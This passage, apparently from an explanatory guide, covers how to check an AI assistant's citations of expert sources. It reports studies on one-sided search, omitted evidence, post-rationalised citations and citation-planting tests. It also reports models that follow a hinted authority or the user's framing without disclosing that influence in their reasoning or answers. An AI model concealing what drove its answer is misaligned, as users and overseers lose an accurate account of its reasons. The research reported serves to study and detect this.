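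Models given only abstracts are more exposed to this. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, all but the humanities and social science ones, the claims were weakest in the discussion section, where authors usually explain their doubts. The study covers one model and one publisher. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises a related concern that chatbots summarising several studies may not allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

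### If the checker can judge the evidence, why cite an expert?

*Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) objects that using Walton's questions takes "a huge amount of knowledge" about fields and degrees of credibility. The backup evidence question makes this difficulty worse. Answering it seems to require the ability to judge Oravec's measurements, and anyone with that ability could reach a conclusion about the gas without Oravec.

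A checker can judge some of the evidence without being able to judge all of it. The manager can't calculate how gas spreads through a room, but he can see that Oravec's door had a 20 mm gap, measure his own, count the fire tests and look up a retraction. Because the argument is defeasible, one bad answer can be reason enough not to rely on it, and finding one fault takes far less knowledge than showing that there are none.

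*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how laypeople should evaluate experts and choose between rivals. Part of the answer is indirect evidence, such as a track record. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* notes that Goldman uses a separate term, "meta-expertise", for knowing who is an expert in a field. A checker needs a little meta-expertise to judge the source of one claim at a time. Some philosophers doubt that laypeople judge indirect evidence any better than they judge the evidence for the claim itself. Track records are certainly hard to use for rare disasters, because years can pass before a disaster exposes a bad adviser.

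In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts share the biases of novices and questions why an expert's judgment should count as evidence. If he is right, even an incomplete check of the expert's data is worth making.

The partial checks can give the manager a reason to keep the fan, but he can't use them to judge whether Oravec put the gas sensors in the right places or how a smaller room would change the result. He needs an engineer for that, and he can now ask precisely whether this room would stay safe without a fan if two cells failed with the door shut.

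## Do other experts agree, and what was left out?

The three fire-test reports in the cabinet answer could pass every check so far even if a dozen other laboratories had seen explosions, because those checks apply only to the sources the answer cites.

Walton's consistency question is about the sources that don't appear, so the checker has to run a new search.

Software for detecting cherry-picking can miss omitted evidence. In *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) compare the pieces of evidence supplied with a claim and flag possible cherry-picking when two of them conflict. But a carefully picked set of sources contains no conflicts, so three favourable test reports would pass. On a small set of claims chosen to suit its rules, their program reached an F1 score of 0.50 across its three verdicts, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o mini.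 Better accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because neither program received the omitted evidence.

### Three favourable tests out of twenty

Suppose the manager searches for himself and finds 20 published fire tests of cabinets like his, including the three that the assistant cited. Only 5 of the 20 found no hazard. There are 10 ways to choose three tests from those 5, and 1,140 ways to choose three from all 20. If the assistant had drawn its three tests at random, the probability that all of them would be favourable is

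10/1140 ≈ 0.9%

So a random draw is a poor explanation for the assistant's choice. That conclusion depends entirely on what the tests the answer didn't mention found. If 15 of the 20 had found no hazard, the probability would be 455/1140, or about 40%, and three favourable citations would be unremarkable.

The low probability doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead the manager, because search tools rank their results rather than drawing them at random. If the first page of results listed all five favourable tests and only one of the others, an assistant that picked three at random from that page would cite only favourable tests half the time (10 of 20 combinations). Manufacturers also have good reason to publicise a pass. The probability that the selection was innocent would depend on how common such explanations are, so it isn't 0.9%. Whatever the cause, the answer left out all fifteen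 tests that found a hazard.

The count of 20 also has weaknesses, because several reports may describe the same test and some failures may never have been published. The checker still has to ask what evidence supports each result.

### How a search becomes one-sided

A research agent can end up with a one-sided set of sources without making any identifiable mistake. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how an early document that supports a claim leads the agent to write similar queries, open more supporting documents and stop before it reaches the contrary ones. Its report can then summarize the documents it read accurately, even though they are not representative of the available evidence.

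The researchers measured the effect by fixing a pool of documents for each question and scoring each document from −1 (evidence for one side) to +1 (evidence for the other). They compared the pool's average score with the average for the documents the agent opened. Each agent searched the same pool twice, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents first.

With Open Deep Research, a public agent, changing the order moved the average of the first two documents by 0.58 on this two-point scale. By the fourth search, the paired runs used different queries in 64% of cases. On 200 medical questions, where two smaller models read four documents each, the average moved by 0.24. Real search engines rarely sort results so completely by conclusion, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary use.

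Classifying the evidence by the average of the first two documents also gave the wrong category (for, against or neutral) 49% of the time. That figure is less informative, because even a fair sample of two documents will often be misleading.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to correct the bias with a method that gives extra weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open and predicts the content of those it never opened. With Open Deep Research, this cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. The predictions alone reduced it to 0.24, so most of the improvement came from taking the unread documents into account. Someone with only the finished answer can't apply the method, because it requires the full list of documents and the agent's probability of choosing each one.

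Agents can also stop too early. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark with misleading evidence, reports that agents often accept an attractive direct answer without reconciling it with the underlying records. The accuracy of one agent running GPT-5.4 was 48 points lower on noisy sets of documents than on clean ones. In the cabinet example, an agent might accept a brochure that says "passed" even though the laboratory's own log records a build-up of gas.

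### How often answers give only one side

For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked commercial AI systems 168 questions in August 2025. The questions came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates, and their wording could favour one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The researchers used a model to label the statements in each answer as for, against or neutral, and counted an answer as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against.

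| System and mode | One-sided answers | Average statements per answer | Average sources listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 141.6 | 18.3 |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 30.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 34.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 23.9 | 33.2 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 36.7 | 3.6 |

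An answer can list many sources and still be one-sided. YouChat listed 57 sources on average, yet nearly two thirds of its answers gave only one side. The answers tended to be cautious in tone, and fewer than 20% in any of these modes were both one-sided and highly confident. But readers can't tell from a cautious tone what the missing sources contain.

The percentages could understate or overstate bias. An answer passed if it had a single opposing sentence, so some passing answers may have been badly unbalanced. But an answer with only neutral statements failed. The audit judged just 13% of Copilot's statements relevant to the question, which may partly explain its very high rate. Some questions also deserve a one-sided answer because the evidence favors one side. The systems are also now more than a year old.

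Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep research mode about the same debate in opposite wordings, and its answers supported whichever view the question implied. A manager who asks "Why is it safe to leave out the fan?" may therefore get a well-sourced case for leaving it out.

### The search for contrary sources

1. Search for the question, not the conclusion. "Battery cabinet safe without ventilation" will mostly find pages that use those words. "Gas from failed battery cabinet in closed room, test results" leaves the answer open. Then search once for each possible answer, using the words its supporters would use, such as "passed" and "explosion".
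2. Look for systematic reviews and official assessments. The authors of a systematic review set out how they searched and which studies they would include, which makes it harder to drop the inconvenient ones. Check when their search ended and whether they covered the situation in question. For the cabinet, official assessments could include a fire authority's guidance and reports on past accidents.
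3. Ask for the strongest contrary source. Put the request to someone in the field, or to a model in a new conversation: "What is the best evidence that a cabinet like this needs a fan?" Whatever comes back needs the same existence and content checks as the original citations. Also look through later papers that cite the answer's sources, because critics usually cite the work they criticise.
4. Decide in advance when to stop, for example after the first 50 results in each of two databases. A checker who stops at the first reassuring result is repeating the agent's mistake.
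5. Record the search: the databases, the exact search terms, the date, the number of results and any site that refused access. If the checker sets a contrary source aside, the record should give the reason.

The record of the search lets someone else judge how much weight to give "no contrary source found". The finding deserves considerable weight if it follows a thorough search of a well-indexed field, but very little if it follows a single query to a chatbot.

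### What AI tools miss

A test with a known answer shows how incomplete a model's search can be. In 2025, meteorologists published a review of the research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They had searched four collections for the exact phrase and found 102 articles. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find those articles without using the review.

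OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, found the most articles, with 42. ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web interface 7. Together they found 57 of the 102. The other 45 may include some that Gemini counted but didn't name. Eighteen of the 102 articles discussed the plume in substance rather than in passing, and each tool found between 4 and 12 of those.

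The tools missed some kinds of articles more often than others. They found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. They found just 2 of the 11 articles that the journal *Weather* published before 2005, because the publisher offers the text of those articles only as scanned images, which a search can't match. Claude Code at first found none of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals because the society's website blocked its automated requests, even though the articles are free to read a year after publication. The number of results also depended on the database. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

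After one of the researchers signed in to a university library, Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Signing in also got the tools past blocks on some sites, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the library's subscriptions. Each tool ran only once per condition, so some of the differences between tools may be due to chance.

These rates give a rough idea of how easily a search can miss contrary evidence. If a tool finds 42 of 102 relevant papers, it has about a 59% chance of missing any one contrary paper. If there are three, the chance of missing them all is about 20% (0.59³), assuming the tool misses each one independently. The chance could well be higher, since the three papers might all be old or in the same blocked journal. A search for contrary findings may also be harder than this test, in which every article contained the same two words.

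Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend searching with library access, reviewing cases where a site blocked the tool, searching publishers' websites directly and looking for older work separately. For fire safety, the checker should also search the laboratories' own sites and the accident reports that scholarly databases omit.

Models can misreport how far experts agree even when they have all the papers. The researchers gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM the full set of 102 articles and asked each for a synthesis. They told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. All three syntheses still overstated the agreement in the field, and one described it as "absolute consensus".

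When sorting the articles, the tools also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions, so a model that counts supporters this way will find too many. A simple count of papers would also not expose an error that one synthesis picked up from the literature. It called the plume a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, although the original 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer.

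A checker who uses a model for this step should ask for a table instead of a summary, with one row for each source, its finding, and a quotation with a page number. Quotations are much easier to check in a table than scattered through an essay, and the checker can count the findings without relying on the model's description of the field.

### Several models are not several experts

If the manager asks three assistants his question and all of them cite Oravec's paper, their agreement is good evidence that the paper exists, but it doesn't show that experts consider the paper important or accept its conclusion.

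In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how independently models choose their sources. They used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another. In each request, they showed a model 30 of the papers, selected at random, and asked it to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts, so no paper could gain from a famous name.

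All eleven models concentrated their citations on some of the papers. The 12 most-cited papers, a tenth of the total, received between 23.3% of the citations (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Random choice would have given them 15.6%, which is above 10% because some papers would be cited more than others by chance. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although it was shown every paper about 30 times.

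The models largely favoured the same papers, even across companies. The correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.65. The standard formula for the information in *n* equally correlated opinions, with correlation *r*, gives a rough sense of what that means:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 11/(1 + 10 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

On this measure, eleven models count as about one and a half independent models. The formula treats everything the models share as error, which would be wrong if they overlapped because they all picked the best papers.

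The researchers' comparison with people gives some reason to doubt that they were. Eight experts answered 53 of the same requests, and their 12 favourite papers received 18.9% of their citations, when chance alone would have produced 18.7%. One expert answered 41 of the 53 requests, so the comparison can't rule out a weaker shared preference among experts in general.

Most of the models' preference depended on what the abstracts said. When the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different paper's record, the preference moved with the text. The favoured papers tended to be about core methods or theory, and the neglected ones about applications. If models have the same tendency in fire research, they will neglect the sources the manager most needs, such as a test of one type of cabinet in a small closed room.

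Using more models helps much less than lifting the limit on citations. An equal mixture of all eleven models removed 28% of the excess concentration, and the best mixture the researchers found removed about 45%. In trial runs without a citation limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from chance. A checker should therefore ask for every relevant source rather than the best few.

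The experiment covers one topic and measures only which papers models choose from those they are given, not how they search for papers. It also doesn't measure whether experts accept the papers' claims. If several models cite Oravec's paper, the manager still has to check other engineers' published work to see whether they agree with it.

### Biased selection, honest disagreement and minority views

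After finding contrary sources, the checker needs to work out why they differ. Sometimes the experts don't disagree. If the five favourable fire tests took place in open halls and the fifteen others in closed rooms, all twenty laboratories could accept one another's results, because the hazard depends on the room. In that case, the assistant left out the tests most like the manager's storeroom.

In an honest disagreement, qualified people know the same evidence and still reach different conclusions. A good sign of one is that each side cites and answers the other's results. Even careful experts can differ over the same text. The two specialists who scored the Spanish plume syntheses gave identical ratings only 24% of the time and ranked the three tools differently. An answer about a disputed matter should describe the dispute. If it presents one side as settled, its selection of sources is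 biased, even though the disagreement is honest. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on research agents, calls for systems that show contradictions instead of obscuring them.

Models may be able to help map such a dispute. Physicists have argued for decades about why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. For *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) collected about 180,000 papers on superconductivity and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, nearly 18,000 in all. GPT-5-mini scored each of these from 0 to 5 on its support for each of nine rival explanations.

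Of these papers, 5,446 supported at least one explanation, with an average of 1.8 each. No single explanation dominated, but three received most of the support, and the support for each varied with the material and the decade. A checker can use a result like this to see that a field is divided when a model's answer has presented it as united.

The size of each camp depended partly on how the researchers weighted the papers. In one analysis they used

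weighted support = *Z* × *O* × *C* × average of e^(−0.05(2026 − *t*))

*O* is the model's score, *C* is the paper's citation count, *t* is the year each method used in the paper first appeared, and *Z* is a scaling constant. A method introduced in 2006 counts for 37% as much as one introduced in 2026. This weighting raised the support for one explanation of cuprates, the copper-based superconductors. Other reasonable weights would give other results, so a statement such as "most experts think" can depend on a choice of weights that the reader never sees.

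The scores stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the instructions and varied more when they switched models. They ran these checks on 50 papers, using only OpenAI's models. Stable scores can still be wrong, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their method can't reliably tell a supportive citation from a critical one. An explanation also isn't true or false because of the number of papers behind it.

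Their history of the field illustrates that last point. One explanation, based on how electrons interact with vibrations in a material, dominated the early papers. After the discovery of the cuprates in the 1980s, support split among several rival explanations. A count of papers from before then would have shown a near-consensus but been a poor guide to the new materials.

The checker therefore can't dismiss a minority view just because few experts hold it. The checker can learn more by asking what evidence the minority has, whether the majority has answered it, and whether the majority's many papers rest on separate data. Suppose nineteen laboratories tested cabinets in open halls without an explosion, and a twentieth tested one in a closed storeroom and saw it explode. Only the twentieth laboratory would have tested the manager's situation.

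## Did the model rely on the source it cites?

A citation can pass every check so far and still have played no part in producing the answer. The assistant may have learned in training that battery cabinets need no fan, stated it, and then attached a search result that agreed. None of Walton's questions tests for this, and he had little need for one that did, because an argument's strength doesn't depend on how the arguer found it. For example, a precedent can support a lawyer's conclusion even if the lawyer found it after reaching that conclusion.

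### When reliance matters

To decide whether a claim is true, we only need to know whether the source supports it. If Oravec's paper showed that the storeroom was safe without a fan, the manager could use the paper even if the assistant had never opened it. A fire test is equally good evidence whether the assistant read it before or after writing its answer, so Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) go too far when they argue in *Cited but Unused* that a passage which didn't produce the claim lacks "confirmatory power". But an assistant that looks for sources after reaching an answer is more likely to pick favourable ones, which is another reason to search for contrary work.

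Whether the assistant relied on its source matters to someone who wants to judge its reasons or predict its next answer. Suppose a new edition of the Calder Fire Institute's guideline requires a fan. An assistant that works from the guideline will change its advice once it has the new edition, but one that works from memory may repeat the old advice and cite the new edition for it. A company that uses the assistant for two hundred buildings needs to know whether it works from the guideline or from memory.

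### What makes a citation faithful

The usual definition comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search has supplied. A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document is among those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
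- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The second condition is the content check. The third is new, and readers can't tell from an answer's text whether it holds. In the researchers' example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and looked for a document that supported it, which makes the citation post-rationalised. The output is the same in both cases. If the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong.

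The first condition excludes models without search. Under this definition, such a model's citation isn't faithful even if the model learned the claim from the cited paper in training.

Wallat and colleagues also derive two consequences that outsiders can test. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

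### The planting test

Their experiment tests the second consequence.

1. Get an answer. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere built for answering from documents, answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real queries with answers in Wikipedia. It had five passages for each question and cited them.
2. Copy a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin". These snippets were typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words) long.
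3. Add the words to the end of a different passage.
4. Ask again, and see whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The original statement reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. Among those answers, the citation moved in 57% of cases when the altered passage was relevant to the question but not cited in the first answer, 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random passage.

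The paper's abstract describes the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That figure is how often one model cited the altered passage in the condition where it did so most, not the share of its ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. A model could answer from memory, cite the right passage and ignore the altered one. It could also use a passage properly, then switch to the altered one because the same words now appear there too.

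### The same test with a control

Changing a passage may alter a model's citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the test with a control, in which the model gets the same passages without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

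The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and three search agents that other groups had trained from it. Each model had five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers always planted the four consecutive words from the answer that had the most letters. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and recorded which passage it cited.

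In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

The main version of the test uses a relevant passage that the answer hadn't cited. Its control rate must be zero, because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the models ran without randomness, so they give the original answer again. The table shows how often the models cited the passage with the planted words.

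| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three sets draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth draws on other web pages. The researchers don't know why RAGTruth's rates are so much lower, but a rate from one set of questions can't describe a model in general.

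On Natural Questions, the base model's 14.0% is far below Command R+'s 57%. Part of the gap arises because Khan and Bhuyan counted every new answer, while Wallat and colleagues counted only those that repeated the statement. If Wallat and colleagues had also counted the other answers, and none of those had cited the altered passage, their 57% would have been about 36–40%. The rest of the gap could come from the model, the prompt or the choice of words.

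In another version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. The resulting rates of 79–90% are almost meaningless, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cites 100% of the time without any planted words. Subtracting this control gives attributable rates between −10 and −21 percentage points. When the researchers counted only the citation on the matching sentence, the rates were 11–20%, although only one of the four question sets was large enough to give a reliable figure. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement, so the mistake of counting citations anywhere in the answer doesn't necessarily explain their 55%, but they ran no control.

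Rewarding the agents for correct final answers during training didn't detectably make their citations more faithful, and R-Search did significantly worse than the base model on RAGTruth, by 3 points. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions and more than its rate on RAGTruth. Training could therefore have reduced the problem by a quarter without the experiment detecting it. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches.

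Khan and Bhuyan point out another way to interpret the whole test. They had told the models to answer only from the numbered passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following instructions. They could estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of the cases, but they haven't done so.

### Changing what the source says

Abbas and colleagues test the other consequence of the definition, that an answer should change when its source changes. They replace a value, usually a date, throughout the passages and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the new value, and answered from memory if it gives the original one.

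By this test, 1.2–15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell where a claim came from by whether it has a citation.

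These rates depend on how the passage is edited. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was off by 2–5 years, but in 16.3% when it was off by 120–200 years. In some cases that the test counts as ignoring the source, the model may have sensibly rejected an absurd date. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016 Summer Olympics" at the top. That mistake roughly doubled the measured rates.

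In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the date in the passage and the date it remembered, and said that the source seemed wrong. This was better than either expected response, and it is what someone making a safety decision would want from an assistant.

Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic content check did no better than chance at picking out the claims the model had made from memory. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This works well for ordinary answers, where nobody has edited the passages, but it doesn't fit their experiment, in which the cited passages no longer contained the value the model gave. A person comparing the model's date with the one in the passage would have noticed the mismatch, so the checking program was also weak.

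A model may depend on an authority less than its explanation suggests. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven open models decide legal cases and name the authority they applied. They kept the facts the same and swapped the authority, for example by asking about the right to private life and then about the ban on torture. The models named the correct authority in 66.7–100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed in only 30.0–76.7% of human rights and US Supreme Court cases.

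An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate neither right. Cases where the correct verdicts differ are better evidence, because a model has to change its answer to be right both times. Each model received 12 such contract cases, and the verdict changed in 50.0–66.7% of them. But rewording a human rights question without changing its meaning also changed 13.8–23.3% of verdicts, so not every change after a swap is a response to the authority.

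In a separate test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the text alone. This changed at most 21.7% of answers. The surrounding text may have contained everything the model needed, in which case it was right to keep the same answer.

### How a model attaches a citation

If a model's citations can change while its answers stay the same, different processes inside the model may be producing the two. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the process that adds the citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model pairs of prompts with the same question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" One prompt in each pair included a document that answered the question, and the other included an unrelated document of the same form. The model normally cites only the document that answers the question.

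The researchers then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence with a full stop:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term is the strength of that preference in the altered run, the run with the unrelated document, or the run with the relevant document. A score of 1 means the copied activity fully restored the citation.

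They found that the model first matches the subject of the question with the same word in the document. The activity at "Uganda" in the question indicates that the document also mentions Uganda, and copying that activity was enough to restore or remove the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the decision whether to cite, and later layers complete it at the end of the answer. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

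Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation can come from a process running in parallel with the one that produces the answer. Boosting the citation components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers, which supports this conclusion. But the researchers didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time, and their unrelated documents were about entirely different subjects. A document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital would better test whether the model cites a document because it contains a matching word.

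### An authority that the answer doesn't mention

The assistant can also make the opposite mistake and leave out an authority that changed its answer. Suppose the manager mentions that his fire consultant thinks a fan is unnecessary, and the assistant agrees and cites Oravec. It may have agreed because of the consultant's opinion, but it gives the paper as its reason.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often models disclose such an influence. Twelve open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, took 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. One type of hint always attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject. In 2,034 cases, a model switched to the professor's answer.

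The disclosure rate for these cases depends on how disclosure is defined. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgment of the hint's role in 53.9% of them. A second method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models, gave 97.3%. Both figures can be right if the reasoning nearly always mentions the professor but often doesn't acknowledge that the professor's view determined the answer. Sonnet's stricter test is more useful here, because the reasoning can mention an opinion and present the answer as independently derived even when the model followed the opinion.

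Young built on *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which found lower rates across several kinds of hint (25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1). Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit.

Many users see only the final answer, which is much less likely than the reasoning to mention the hint. In a keyword search across all the hint types, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be so short that it leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, the manager can't conclude that his remark had no effect just because the answer doesn't mention it.

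Reading the reasoning may not settle the question either. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and similar work found hints that changed answers without appearing in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might cause one plainly illogical step or slightly bias many steps, in which case no single sentence would look wrong.

### What a user can test

The manager can't look inside the assistant, but he can change what he gives it. He should paste the source into a new conversation, turn off web search if possible so that the assistant can't find other documents, and ask exactly the same question each time.

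| What he changes | If the advice changes | If the advice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the source | The advice depended on it | The assistant may already know the claim, or another source may support it |
| Reverses the source's finding | The assistant follows the text | It may be answering from memory, or it may have judged the altered text wrong |
| Replaces the institute's name with an unknown one | The name carries weight | The name made no visible difference |
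| Deletes his remark about the consultant | The remark influenced the advice | The remark probably wasn't decisive |

For the second test, he could edit Oravec's passage to state that gas from a single failed cell ignites even with a 20 mm gap. He should change the finding wherever it appears, including the title and abstract, and make the new version believable. He should mark the edited copy clearly and delete it afterwards, because an altered safety document could mislead a colleague.

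Assistants often give different answers to the same question, so one run of each version isn't enough. Suppose he asks five times with the original paper and five times with the edited one, and the assistant recommends a fan once with the original and four times with the edited version. The difference is 60 percentage points (80% − 20%), but chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided toward the edited version about 10% of the time. Five of the ten answers recommend a fan, and in 26 of the 252 ways to choose which five, at least four fall in the edited group. With ten runs of each version and the same percentages, the probability falls to about 1%.

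*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) also repeats its removal test, comparing the original answer with four new ones generated without the source. It notes that the test measures dependence, not internal reliance. If a source only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, removing it changes nothing, so the test shows no influence.

This limits what the manager can learn about the answer he already has. If the assistant had learned in training that healthy cells release little gas, and the paper also states this, both may have contributed to the answer. Removing the paper doesn't remove what the assistant learned in training, and editing the paper creates a conflict with that training that wasn't there the first time.

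Access to a model's internal probabilities helps only a little. The better methods that Abbas and colleagues compared measure how the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed word. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, these methods pick out the one from memory about 79% of the time on average, while guessing would get 50%. But claims from memory are rare, so even at best more than half of the warnings were false alarms. These methods also mainly detect what a model had already learned, which isn't the same as what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it gave the value in the edited passages for 191 of them.

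## Who should answer the questions: a person, the same model or a second model?

The building manager can ask the assistant the questions, ask another company's model, or look up the answers himself. Whichever he chooses, somebody has to write the questions first, and a model that writes good questions may still answer them badly.

### Writing the questions

Walton's questions are general, so somebody has to adapt them to the claim. For the fourth sentence of the cabinet answer, the opinion question becomes "Where does the Calder Fire Institute's guideline allow a battery cabinet indoors without mechanical ventilation?"

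Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, compared two ways of producing critical questions for 21 passages from spoken debates. They filled in Walton's templates by hand, and they asked two models, Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-13B, to write their own questions. The models wrote 495 questions, but only 137 (28%) were distinct, fitted the passage and could weaken an argument in it.

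Some of the failed questions brought in topics the speaker hadn't mentioned, or attacked a position the speaker didn't hold. Others would fit any argument ("What assumptions is the argument making?") or asked for background that couldn't affect the conclusion. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt reduced the share of Zephyr's questions that were relevant from 68% to 29%, largely because it wrote more questions that would fit any argument.

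Questions about the source made up 10.9% of the template questions but only 2.9% of the models' valid questions. This is weak evidence about how models would question a cited expert, because only one of the 60 arguments in the sample was an argument from expert opinion. Of the models' valid questions, 16.4% were about what a term meant, a kind of question the templates lacked. A good question of this kind about the cabinet answer would be "What counts as an ordinary door?"

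The templates also need checking. The pilot's questions for expert opinion cover whether anyone can check the expert's words and whether important qualifications may be missing, but none covers the expert's honesty or bias.

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) expands the pilot into a benchmark, CQs-Gen, with 220 texts and 4,976 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers rated 61% of the questions useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. Even after three rounds of work on the instructions, they often disagreed about whether a question was worth asking. Their agreement was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

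Models did far worse at the same task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models rated the usefulness of questions directly, their agreement with people never exceeded 0.1. Claude was much better at finding a question with the same meaning among those people had already rated, where its agreement with people doing the same matching was 0.57. Newer models may do better.

Thirteen teams then competed to write three questions for each of 34 texts. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, report that 69 of the winning team's 102 questions (67.6%) were useful, compared with 64 of the runner-up's. An automatic score had ranked the runner-up first, and the order changed only when people rated the questions that the program couldn't match to a reference.

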